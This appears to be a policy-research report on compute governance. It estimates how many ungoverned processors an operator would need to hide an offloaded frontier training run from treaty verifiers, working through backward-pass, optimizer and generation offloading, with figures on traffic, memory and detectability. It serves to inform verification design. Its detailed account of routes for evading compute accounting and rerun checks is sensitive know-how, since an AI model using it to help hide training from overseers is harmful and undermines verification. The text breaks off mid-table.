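# The supply of ungoverned processors for offloaded AI training

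## What makes a processor ungoverned, and why does it matter for detecting hidden training?

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence through the hardware developers use to build it. Companies train the largest AI models on thousands of accelerators, processors designed for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. Examples are Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Accelerators are easier to control than data or algorithms because nobody can copy chips over the internet and only a few companies make them. They are also rare, so rules aimed at them could leave most of computing alone. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, put high-end data-center AI chips at less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

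Many proposals for detecting hidden training rely on a governance mechanism, a feature in or attached to a processor that lets an outside party check or limit what the owner does with it. A processor is governed if a working mechanism applies to it and ungoverned otherwise. The operator runs the hardware, and the verifier, which might be a domestic regulator or, under a treaty, a foreign government, checks whether the operator follows the rules.

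Neural-network arithmetic runs on almost any processor. An operator with ten thousand governed accelerators may also have older accelerators, gaming cards or ordinary servers, and could move part of a training computation onto them, which is called offloading. How much this should worry a verifier depends on how much ungoverned hardware exists and how much of it a large training run would need. Estimating either quantity requires first defining which processors count as ungoverned.

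### A training step and its parts

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. Each step of training has three parts. In the forward pass, the processor runs a batch of examples through the network to compute its outputs, which for a language model are predictions of the next piece of text. A loss function L then measures the error of those predictions as a single number. In the backward pass, the processor works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which consists of the derivative g = ∂L/∂w for every weight w. This derivative is the rate at which the error would change if w rose slightly. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In the optimizer step, the processor moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The simplest rule is w ← w − ηg, where η is a small constant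 that scales the move. The cycle then repeats with new batches, many thousands of times.

No frontier developer trains a model on one chip. In the most common arrangement, each group of accelerators computes a gradient from its own share of the batch, the groups average their gradients, and all of them apply the same update. The computation for each share is the same wherever it runs, and apart from small rounding differences, the gradient carries no mark of the processor that computed it. But the groups have to exchange results, and slow connections delay training, which limits how far apart an operator can place them.

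### What a verifier would check

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three kinds of check on a governed accelerator. The first, compute accounting, uses a meter in the chip to count clock cycles or another measure of activity. A protected part of the chip signs the count with a private key, and the verifier checks the signature with the matching public key. The signed counts from a cluster add up to the size of the job in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The second, workload classification, uses patterns such as steady peak throughput and the traffic between chips to tell AI training from other uses. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports 95% accuracy for such classifiers across ten model architectures in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who tries to mislead. The third, detailed workload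 verification, would establish facts about the model or its data without exposing the code, such as whether the developer ran a required safety evaluation.

Rules that set a limit in FLOP depend on compute accounting, which offloading undermines. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and an operator does 8 × 10^23 FLOP on governed accelerators and another 4 × 10^23 on old cards in a different building. The run totals 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth over the limit. The signed counts are authentic and add up correctly, but they cover only the governed chips, so the verifier sees a run at 80% of the limit. The operator doesn't have to break any security feature. O'Gara and colleagues make the general point that an operator can report selectively unless the verifier knows which devices took part.

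Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verifier has to establish four things: that operators declare their computing accurately, that the declared models obey the rules, that known data centers do nothing large beyond what they declare, and that nobody has a large undeclared stock of chips. Mechanisms on accelerators can help a great deal with the first three but little with the last, because a mechanism gives no information about chips that lack it. Baker and colleagues concede that even chips that block forbidden workloads would give assurance only after someone had located the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters. A cheater will target whichever of the four is least well guarded, but could also cheat a little on several at once. To catch that, they suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the level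 that the overall rule is meant to catch.

Verifiers might still detect offloading in other ways. Some proposals have the verifier rerun random segments of a declared training run on trusted chips and check whether the results match. A model that absorbed gradients from undeclared machines should fail this test, unless the operator has also falsified the declaration. Devices that log the traffic between servers might also catch the gradients as they arrive. The operator in the example would therefore have more to hide from a verifier who used these methods than from one who only counts. But Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around both the on-chip checks and the external devices until research advances substantially, and much of the equipment does not exist yet.

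### The H100-equivalent

Gaming cards and data-center accelerators are usually compared in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 accelerator. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that the United States and China lead a halt to large-scale training, defines one H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOP/s in FP16, or 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The paper also gives this figure in total processing performance, the measure used in US export controls, which multiplies speed by the number of bits: 989 × 16 = 15,824.

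Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the same theoretical speed as 33 H100s. Each gaming card therefore counts as 0.33 H100-equivalents, and matching 16 H100s takes about 49 cards (16 / 0.33).

The amount of training a cluster can do is its peak speed multiplied by time and by utilization, the fraction of peak speed that a real workload achieves. Scher and colleagues calculate this for 16 H100s at 50% utilization, computing in 8-bit numbers, which doubles the peak speed. The cluster performs 16 × 2 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so it reaches 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

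H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed, so they may greatly overstate how useful a processor with little memory or a slow connection would be in a real training run. Scher and colleagues think memory and connection speed matter less than arithmetic speed, but as a hedge, their limit on clusters also covers memory, at 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s.

### Three ways to be ungoverned

Some processors have no governance mechanism at all. Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020 and still runs in many data centers, predates the features that most proposals would build on. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say more broadly in *How to Catch a GPU* that legacy and general-purpose chips lack built-in security, but Intel and AMD both sell recent server CPUs with protected execution environments. Those environments shield a customer's data from the machine's owner, but they do not give a third party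 information about the job.

Other ungoverned processors have a mechanism that someone has defeated or never turned on. Nvidia once sold gaming cards with a limiter, Lite Hash Rate, that slowed cryptocurrency mining. Miners had unlocked the cards completely by May 2022, and Baker and colleagues count the episode among the industry's security failures. Owners can also avoid a mechanism without attacking it. Scher and colleagues point out that if it depends on new firmware, owners could decline to install the update.

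The remaining processors are ungoverned because the rules don't cover them, whatever features they have. US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required cloud providers to report clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 Gbit/s. In half precision, that is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, so a cluster of 50,000 H100s was legal and did not have to be reported under the order.

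The remedy depends on why a processor is ungoverned. A chip without a mechanism needs to be replaced or retrofitted with a monitoring device. A disabled mechanism calls for inspections. A gap in the rules can be closed only by rewriting them, which may depend more on politics than on engineering.

### What accelerators can do today

Proposals for on-chip governance mostly build on features that already have commercial uses. Secure boot lets a chip start only with firmware that carries an approved signature, so an operator could not quietly remove a meter in the firmware. Attestation is a signed statement from the chip about its identity and firmware that a verifier can check remotely. Confidential computing protects code and data while the chip processes them, even from the machine's owner, and a verifier could use it to test a secret model.

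The H100, from Nvidia's 2022 Hopper generation, has all of these. Ansari describes keys that Nvidia fuses into the GPU during manufacture, a secure boot process that checks the firmware against them, and attestation reports that a protected environment on the server's CPU verifies. Hopper was the first Nvidia generation with confidential computing on the GPU itself, so the A100 and earlier Nvidia GPUs lack it. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has confidential computing too.

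Sources disagree about how many GPUs confidential computing can protect in a single job. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that it does not yet support jobs that span several GPUs, and expects a later product to do so. Nvidia advertises Blackwell as protecting NVLink, the fast connection between neighboring GPUs, which suggests that Ansari's statement is out of date for chips in the same rack. The statement would still hold for a frontier run, which spreads over thousands of chips in many racks.

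The security features are also not very strong. Engineers designed them to protect cloud customers, not to stop a government from cheating on a treaty with chips in its own buildings. Baker and colleagues judge that the features in current and next-generation accelerators are unlikely to be robust. They cite, among other evidence, Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Flaws in silicon usually remain until someone replaces the chip.

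No accelerator in use today has a mechanism that reports its workload to an outside party. Attestation comes closest, but it establishes only which firmware a chip is running, not what the chip computes. The H100 has counters that track operations, memory accesses and power draw, but engineers added them for debugging and did not harden them against tampering. Ansari writes that on-chip metering still needs research and development and has no functional prototypes. Baker and colleagues mention an open-source tool that issues limited certificates about how a model was produced, and a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential evaluations with Anthropic. These are useful demonstrations, but neither prevents an operator from doing other work without disclosing it. Cloud companies know a good deal about their customers from billing records and network data, but a verifier learns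 of it only if the company shares it, and each provider's records cover only its own services.

Every processor in the world is therefore currently ungoverned in the strict sense. The term distinguishes between chips only from a coverage date, when newly made accelerators must start to carry a mechanism. Data-center accelerators sold before then are legacy accelerators. The coverage date is probably not close. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a mechanism, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in place. Scher and colleagues consider two to five years the most relevant estimate for development, and conclude that for now inspectors would have to visit the chips in person.

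### Where proposals draw the line

A rule about AI hardware must say which hardware it covers, and most proposals are clearest about the easy cases. Baker and colleagues limit themselves to "large-scale" computing, the work that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months, which clearly includes a large data center full of the newest GPUs. They list older AI chips such as the A100, high-end consumer cards such as the RTX 5090, CPUs with powerful AI modules, and smaller data centers as edge cases. They reasonably leave these unresolved, because to police the use of a few dozen accelerators, a verifier would have to watch shops and private homes to make sure that nobody was secretly assembling 100 gaming cards.

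Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs and CPUs out of scope and leave it to later research whether such chips could be used to violate an agreement. This is in tension with their starting principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. If 3,000 gaming cards can do the work of 1,000 H100s, the principle covers the cards too. Koopmanschap and Barten seem aware of the tension, since they name training on consumer GPUs and over slow connections as a trend that will make any given threshold harder to maintain.

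Scher and colleagues say that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and their definition includes hardware that was not designed for AI but can be effectively repurposed for it. Under their proposal, any set of such chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents would have to move into a monitored facility if the chips are in one place, have fast links between them or work together on a job. Smaller sets could stay where they are if their owners do not combine them or use them for prohibited training. They chose 16 partly because few individuals own that much (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and partly because even smaller clusters would be too hard to find.

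The thresholds vary enormously between proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set thresholds: the one by Scher and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues; and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The table gives their figures, with speeds converted at 989 TFLOP/s per H100. The last column shows how long a cluster at the speed threshold, running at its peak, would take to reach the total computation at which oversight begins.

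| Proposal | Oversight of training runs begins at | Prohibition begins at | Oversight of clusters begins at | In H100-equivalents | Time to reach the oversight total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 16 | 7.3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none | 10^25 FLOP | none | n/a | n/a |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s | about 100 | 3.2 years |
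| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s | about 1,000 | 116 days |

The training totals that the proposals prohibit differ by a factor of a thousand. A ban at 10^24 FLOP puts a violation within reach of many more owners of old or ordinary hardware than a ban at 10^27 does. The proposals also set different cluster thresholds. At Baker and colleagues' conversion rate, about 49 gaming cards cross the threshold of Scher and colleagues, about 300 cross that of Miotti and colleagues, and about 3,000 cross Aguirre's. The strictest proposal is therefore the most vulnerable to ungoverned processors, but it also covers the most processors that would otherwise be ungoverned.

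Monitoring thresholds also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year, and infer that the size of cluster worth monitoring falls at the same rate. At that rate, a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop by a factor of 27 in three years, to about 0.6, which is less than two gaming cards. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one reason they want to restrict research on training algorithms as well as hardware.

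### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, which aims to stop chip smuggling to China, has probably come closer to becoming law than any other proposal to require on-chip mechanisms. At the end of 2024, US officials could not reliably tell who held an AI chip after export or how the holder was using it, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. The Act addresses who holds a chip and where it is.

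The amendment text that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in June applies to covered chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require these chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that enables reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted them to a destination of concern. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the definition from the March version, which allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, reasonably objects that audits at predictable times let a smuggler move chips beforehand. The option that has drawn the most attention is the ping, in which a chip answers a signal from a server at a known location and the delay puts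 an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

A ping shows where a chip is, but not what it computes. The bill's supporters present this restraint as a virtue. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* stresses that the version of the bill it discusses may not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. An exported H100 that complied with the Act would therefore remain ungoverned under a training rule, and the Act would not cover an H100 in a Virginia data center at all.

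The bill has wide support in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative policy group that favors it. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that a Senate amendment would add it and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress nearly always passes. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March, but its member Nvidia seems to have been less pessimistic in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says company representatives told him they could do the tracking. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.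 On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a slate of chip bills that committee members want in the defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The bill was not yet law at that point.

If the Act passes, it would give verifiers of training rules some indirect help. Baker and colleagues include checks on the location and ownership of chips among the ways to find undeclared clusters, and the Act would begin such checks for exported accelerators. It would not cover gaming cards below its performance threshold, server CPUs, or accelerators that never leave the United States.

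## How much ungoverned hardware would an offloaded frontier run need?

The number of processors an operator would have to find depends on the size of the training run, the speed of the processors and the time available. Data sheets list the speeds and the operator chooses the time, but developers rarely publish the size of a run, so outsiders have had to estimate it. A disclosure by Anthropic in December 2026 suggests that some of these estimates were too high.

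### How large frontier runs are

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. His article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), responds to OpenAI's proposal that developers pace themselves by this measure.

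Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news account of the article and of a post by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish. The 10^26 figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread.

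This is probably the best evidence about any 2026 frontier run, because it comes from people who know the true numbers. But it gives only an upper bound, and only for "most" models. Anthropic also has a stake in the claim that leading models fall below 10^26 FLOP, because since June it has urged lawmakers to lower the threshold at which safety laws apply to large developers from that level to 10^25 FLOP.

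The largest models may well be the exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of training compute on LessWrong, pointed out in backslashN's thread that the wording allows for the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He assumes 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0, released in June, and guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger successor whose pretraining Anthropic has put off until January 2027. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which charts twelve leading models since 2012, also puts 2026 frontier runs at about 3 × 10^26. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though both figures are outsiders' estimates.

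Extrapolating the trend of earlier years gives a higher count of models above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first such model, and projected about 30 by the start of 2027. That projection relies on the compute of frontier runs growing four to five times a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that data on closed models have been scarce since early 2025. For Anthropic, at least, the trend seems too steep. According to a note by the writer Ethan Mollick, which the blogger Simon Willison (2025) reposted in March, the company told Mollick in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Twenty-one months later, most of its new models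 were still below 10^26 FLOP.

Kaplan attributes recent progress more to better algorithms than to larger runs. 机器之心 reports the article's forecast that even a developer that put no limit on its own pace might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. backslashN reads the disclosure as very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods that became available later in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a developer reproducing it with those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP.

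Two run sizes therefore make sensible yardsticks. An operator using current methods might need roughly 10^26 FLOP to match the best public models of mid-2026, and 10^27 FLOP represents the next, larger generation. The true requirement for either goal could easily be a factor of three higher or lower.

### From FLOP to accelerators

A run of F FLOP that must finish in T seconds, on accelerators with a peak speed of P FLOP/s and utilization U, needs

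N = F / (P × U × T)

accelerators. Developers use the same relation in the other direction to work out the compute of a finished run. *Thomson* (2026), the report of a project that continued the training of existing models, multiplies the number of chips by seconds, peak speed and utilization to check its total against the thresholds in the EU's AI Act.

If an accelerator's peak performance P is 10^15 FLOP/s (one H100-equivalent, rounded up by about 1%), utilization U is 35% and training time T is 90 days, or 7.776 × 10^6 seconds, each accelerator contributes 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2.72 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^27 FLOP then needs 10^27 / (2.72 × 10^21) ≈ 367,000 H100-equivalents. This number is proportional to the total FLOP of the run and inversely proportional to its length.

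| Run size | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 36,700 | 18,400 | 9,100 |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 110,000 | 55,100 | 27,200 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 367,000 | 184,000 | 90,600 |
| 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 551,000 | 276,000 | 136,000 |

A much smaller run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, would take 367 H100-equivalents 90 days.

After the Anthropic disclosure, Nesov lowered an estimate for the Opus 4 models from 50,000 H100s to 25,000, at a utilization of perhaps 40%. As a rough check, 25,000 H100s at that utilization perform about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days, just under Anthropic's limit.

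Utilization is the least certain input. *Thomson* reports measured utilization of 85% for continued pretraining on long sequences and 56% for one stage of reinforcement learning. Its compute estimate for the larger of its two models was 2.2 times what a cautious, uniform assumption of 30% would have implied, and the chips averaged about 65% of their peak over that model's training. An operator who could sustain 65% on a 10^27 run would need 198,000 H100-equivalents instead of 367,000. But *Thomson*'s larger model took only about 88,000 GPU-hours, which 41 GPUs could supply in 90 days, and a run across hundreds of thousands of chips loses time to failures and to waiting for data. A cluster of old or mismatched processors with slow links would probably do worse still. At 20% utilization, the need rises to 643,000.

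The figures here assume 16-bit training throughout. Training entirely in 8-bit would halve the hardware needed. Nesov has a related complaint that nobody outside Anthropic knows which kind of FLOP the company's limit refers to.

#### Longer runs

An operator short of hardware can train for longer, as commercial developers have done. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, a trend it thinks may end around 2027. On the simple formula, extending a 10^27 FLOP run from 90 days to a year reduces the hardware needed by a factor of about four, to 90,600 H100-equivalents.

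The saving from a longer run is smaller if the operator wants a competitive model on the day the run ends, because training methods improve during the run. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A run that lasts T years then needs 3^T times as much compute as one using the newest methods on the final day, so the number of accelerators is proportional to 3^T / T. This is smallest at T = 1/ln 3 ≈ 0.91 years, or about eleven months. A 90-day run needs 1.8 times as much hardware as a run of that length. Beyond eleven months the hardware needed rises again, and at two years only about a third of the saving remains.

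So waiting gets an operator who is racing the frontier a little less than a factor of two. This calculation somewhat understates the gain, since developers can adopt some improvements partway through training. Nesov thinks that both OpenAI and Anthropic keep pretraining the same model across several releases. The calculation also assumes that methods elsewhere keep improving. The full factor of four would apply under a treaty that stopped research on training algorithms, or to an operator who only wanted to reach a fixed level of capability.

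#### Set against what developers have

Frontier AI companies already use more chips than a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents in use at OpenAI, 1.19 million at Anthropic (with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million) and 615,000 at SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers it covers. The 10^27 run would have occupied about a fifth of OpenAI's total and three fifths of SpaceXAI's. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would have occupied 2% and 6%. At 35% utilization, Anthropic's entire fleet could have completed 10^26 FLOP in under three days.

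The yardstick covers only the final run. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs, and Kaplan similarly argues that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. An operator who also had to hide the experiments would need more hardware, possibly several times more. But most experiments are small, and a per-run limit would let the operator do many of them openly.

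### Case 1: offloading the gradients

An operator might leave the forward passes on governed accelerators and move the backward passes elsewhere. The amount of arithmetic this would move depends on what each layer computes. A layer multiplies a vector x of intermediate results by a matrix of weights W to produce y = Wx. If x and y each contain d numbers, W contains d² weights, and the product takes d² multiplications and about as many additions, or about 2d² FLOP per token (a word or piece of a word).

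The backward pass receives ∂L/∂y, the derivative of the error with respect to the layer's output, and computes two products. Wᵀ(∂L/∂y) is the derivative that the previous layer needs, and (∂L/∂y)xᵀ is the gradient for the weights. Each product takes 2d² FLOP, so the backward pass takes 4d², twice the forward pass's 2d². *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) also gives a ratio of about two to one, and treats it as a physical constraint on anyone who trains a model, because the additional arithmetic consumes energy.

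The backward pass therefore accounts for two thirds of the run's FLOP. It would need 245,000 H100-equivalents for a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP, and 24,500 for one of 10^26 FLOP.

These figures are an unrealistic lower bound. The gradient for the weights, (∂L/∂y)xᵀ, contains x, which the forward pass computes separately for every layer and token. If the forward pass ran on a governed accelerator, the operator has to send x to the ungoverned processors or recompute it there.

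#### Sending the intermediate results

For each token and each square matrix, the operator sends d two-byte numbers and the ungoverned processor performs 4d² FLOP with them, so the traffic is 2d / 4d² = 1/(2d) bytes per FLOP. If d is 16,000, which seems reasonable for a large model, the processor has to receive one byte for every 32,000 FLOP. An H100-equivalent at 35% utilization performs 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so it has to receive about 11 gigabytes per second, or nearly 90 Gbit/s, continuously for 90 days. The 245,000 H100-equivalents together would receive 2.7 million gigabytes per second.

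Real layers contain matrices of various shapes, which could roughly halve the traffic, and an operator might reduce it further by sending numbers at lower precision. The traffic would still be comparable to the 100 Gbit/s of networking that Executive Order 14110 used to identify AI clusters. The ungoverned processors would therefore have to be in the same complex as the governed ones, with heavy cabling between them, so an inspector who visited the governed accelerators would have a good chance of finding the others.

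#### Recomputing them

If the operator sends only the training text, the ungoverned processors must also run the forward pass, which is a third of the arithmetic. The need then returns to 367,000 H100-equivalents, and the forward passes on the governed accelerators contribute nothing. An operator could also send some intermediate results and recompute others, which would put the need between 245,000 and 367,000.

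Splitting the forward and backward passes thus saves at most a third of the hardware and adds an enormous amount of traffic. It is more natural to have the ungoverned processors run complete training steps on their own share of the data. They then exchange only gradients and weights with the other processors, as separate groups of accelerators already do in ordinary training. The ungoverned hardware needed is then the offloaded fraction of the run multiplied by N.

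The fraction of a run that must be offloaded depends on how far the operator wants to exceed a limit. An operator who wants to train at 10^27 FLOP while the governed accelerators record only 10^26 must put nine tenths of the run, or 331,000 H100-equivalents, on ungoverned hardware. An operator who wants to exceed a limit of 10^26 by a fifth needs only 7,300. Small violations need little ungoverned hardware, which supports the buffer that Baker and colleagues recommend. If the verifier intervenes at half the legal limit, an operator who stays under 5 × 10^25 on governed accelerators needs at least 18,400 ungoverned H100-equivalents to reach 10^26.

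### Case 2: offloading only the optimizer steps

The optimizer step takes place only once per batch. Many developers use Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

Here β₁, β₂ and ε are constants, and η is the step size. The update, including a small correction for the first steps, takes about 15 FLOP per weight regardless of batch size.

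For a model of two trillion weights, that is 3 × 10^13 FLOP per step. Over 100,000 steps it comes to 3 × 10^18 FLOP, three billionths of a 10^27 FLOP run. A single H100 at 35% utilization could do this arithmetic in under two and a half hours if its memory could hold the numbers.

A single H100 could not hold the optimizer's data, although the arithmetic barely requires one. The optimizer stores each weight (w) and two running averages for it (m and v). Each of these takes four bytes in the usual 32-bit format, so a model with 2 trillion weights needs 24 TB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the data would fill 300 of them. It would also fit in the ordinary memory of 24 servers with a terabyte each.

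Two trillion weights may be too few for the newest models. A commenter on the LessWrong post *my picture of the present in ai* guesses that Anthropic's Mythos might have about 10 trillion and the OpenAI model code-named Spud six or seven trillion, based on the memory of the hardware they run on. At 10 trillion weights, the data grow to 120 TB, which would fill the memory of 1,500 H100s. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights to process each token, about an eighth in GPT-4 by the commenter's estimate and about a thirtieth in the open model Kimi K2. The optimizer has to store all of the weights, so its memory can grow much faster than the amount of arithmetic in the run.

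Memory bandwidth is a further constraint. At each step, the processor reads 16 bytes per weight (the weight, its two averages and its gradient) and writes back 12, or 56 TB in total for two trillion weights. A run with 100,000 steps in 90 days takes one step every 78 seconds. If the operator lets the optimizer delay each step by no more than 5%, the optimizer has about four seconds, and the memory must deliver roughly 14 TB per second. Spread over 24 servers, that is about 600 GB per second each. The discussion of CPUs below uses measurements of real server CPUs to assess whether that is realistic. The network must also carry 8 TB of gradients in and 8 TB of weights out at every step. Doing so within the same four seconds would take about 4 TB per second, several hundred times less than the traffic for the backward passes.

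An operator could easily obtain a few hundred accelerators or a few dozen servers, but offloading this part of the work would not help evade compute accounting, because the governed accelerators would still perform and record all but a few billionths of the FLOP. It would matter only for a rule or monitoring method that identifies training by changes to the weights. A verifier who relies on such a method should assume that operators can move this part of the work, and should also count FLOP.

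### Case 3: offloading generation

Reinforcement learning involves a lot of computation that needs no backward pass or optimizer step. The model first writes attempts at a task, often many per task, which takes only forward passes. A grader then scores the attempts, and the training step begins after that. Generating synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from, also takes only forward passes.

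Generation is much easier to separate from the rest of a run than the backward pass is. The ungoverned processors send back text, at a few bytes per token instead of the megabytes in case 1, so they can be in another country. Each group of processors must hold a copy of the model, though. At one byte per weight, two trillion weights fill the memory of 25 H100s, or of 63 cards with 32 GB each, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090. In reinforcement learning, the operator also has to send out updated weights from time to time as the model improves.

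If generation makes up a share s of the run's FLOP, offloading it requires

N_gen = s × F / (P × U_gen × T)

accelerators, where U_gen is the utilization during generation. When U_gen equals the 35% assumed for the rest of the run, this is just s × N, or 3,670 H100-equivalents for every percentage point of a 10^27 run.

But U_gen is often lower. A model writes one token at a time, and the processor must reread the weights from memory for each one, so memory speed is often the limit and the arithmetic units sit idle. If utilization during generation were half that of training, the operator would need twice the hardware. Fast memory is therefore more useful in this case than a processor's H100-equivalent rating suggests, and processors with slow memory are less useful.

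#### How large the share could be

Generation's share of the FLOP depends on how many tokens the model generates for each token it trains on. If a forward pass over one token takes c FLOP, a training step on that token takes 3c, for the forward and backward passes. If the model generates k tokens for every token it trains on, generation accounts for k / (k + 3) of the FLOP, which is 25% at k = 1, 50% at k = 3 and 75% at k = 9. k rises when the operator discards most of the attempts, as happens when tasks are hard. With synthetic data, the model that generates the text may be bigger than the one being trained. If it uses four times as much compute per token and the smaller model trains on each generated token once, generation takes 4/7 of the FLOP, or 57%.

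These shares apply to the part of the run that uses generated text. If that part is a fraction r of the run, then s = r × k / (k + 3). For example, with half the run in reinforcement learning and k = 3, s is 25%, and a 10^27 run needs 92,000 H100-equivalents for generation.

Outsiders cannot observe r or k for a frontier model, so any value of s is an assumption, but indirect evidence suggests that r has grown. 机器之心 relays data from Kaplan's article showing that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, while their scores on Anthropic's combined index of capabilities rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. These gains came mostly from reinforcement learning, though a gain in capability is weak evidence of how much FLOP it took. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would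 push developers toward small models with very heavy reinforcement learning. Anthropic's argument therefore implies that regulation could raise the generated share.

Whether the operator needs ungoverned hardware to generate the text depends on whether the rule counts generation, which is the same computation as serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and running its products, so a large developer has hundreds of thousands of accelerators doing forward passes at any moment. If the rule counted only training steps, the operator could generate the text openly on governed accelerators, and the run could be several times larger than the rule's count without any offloading. A rule that also counted generation would close that gap and give the operator a reason to use ungoverned processors.

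Counting is also harder here than in the other cases. A verifier who reruns a segment of declared training can confirm that the stated data lead to the stated weights, but not where the data came from. An operator who generated half the run's data on old accelerators abroad could still hand over a complete and accurate record of the training steps. To find the missing compute, the verifier would have to find out how the data were produced and on which machines.

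### The three cases at two run sizes

The table assumes a 90-day run, 35% utilization throughout and a model with two trillion weights. Counts are in H100-equivalents. The row for optimizer steps gives the number of H100s needed to hold the data in memory, which for a given model does not change with the size of the run.

| What runs on ungoverned processors | Share of the run's FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Traffic with the governed accelerators |
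|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 100% | 36,700 | 367,000 | none |
| Case 1: backward passes, with intermediate results sent over | 67% | 24,500 | 245,000 | up to about 90 Gbit/s per H100-equivalent |
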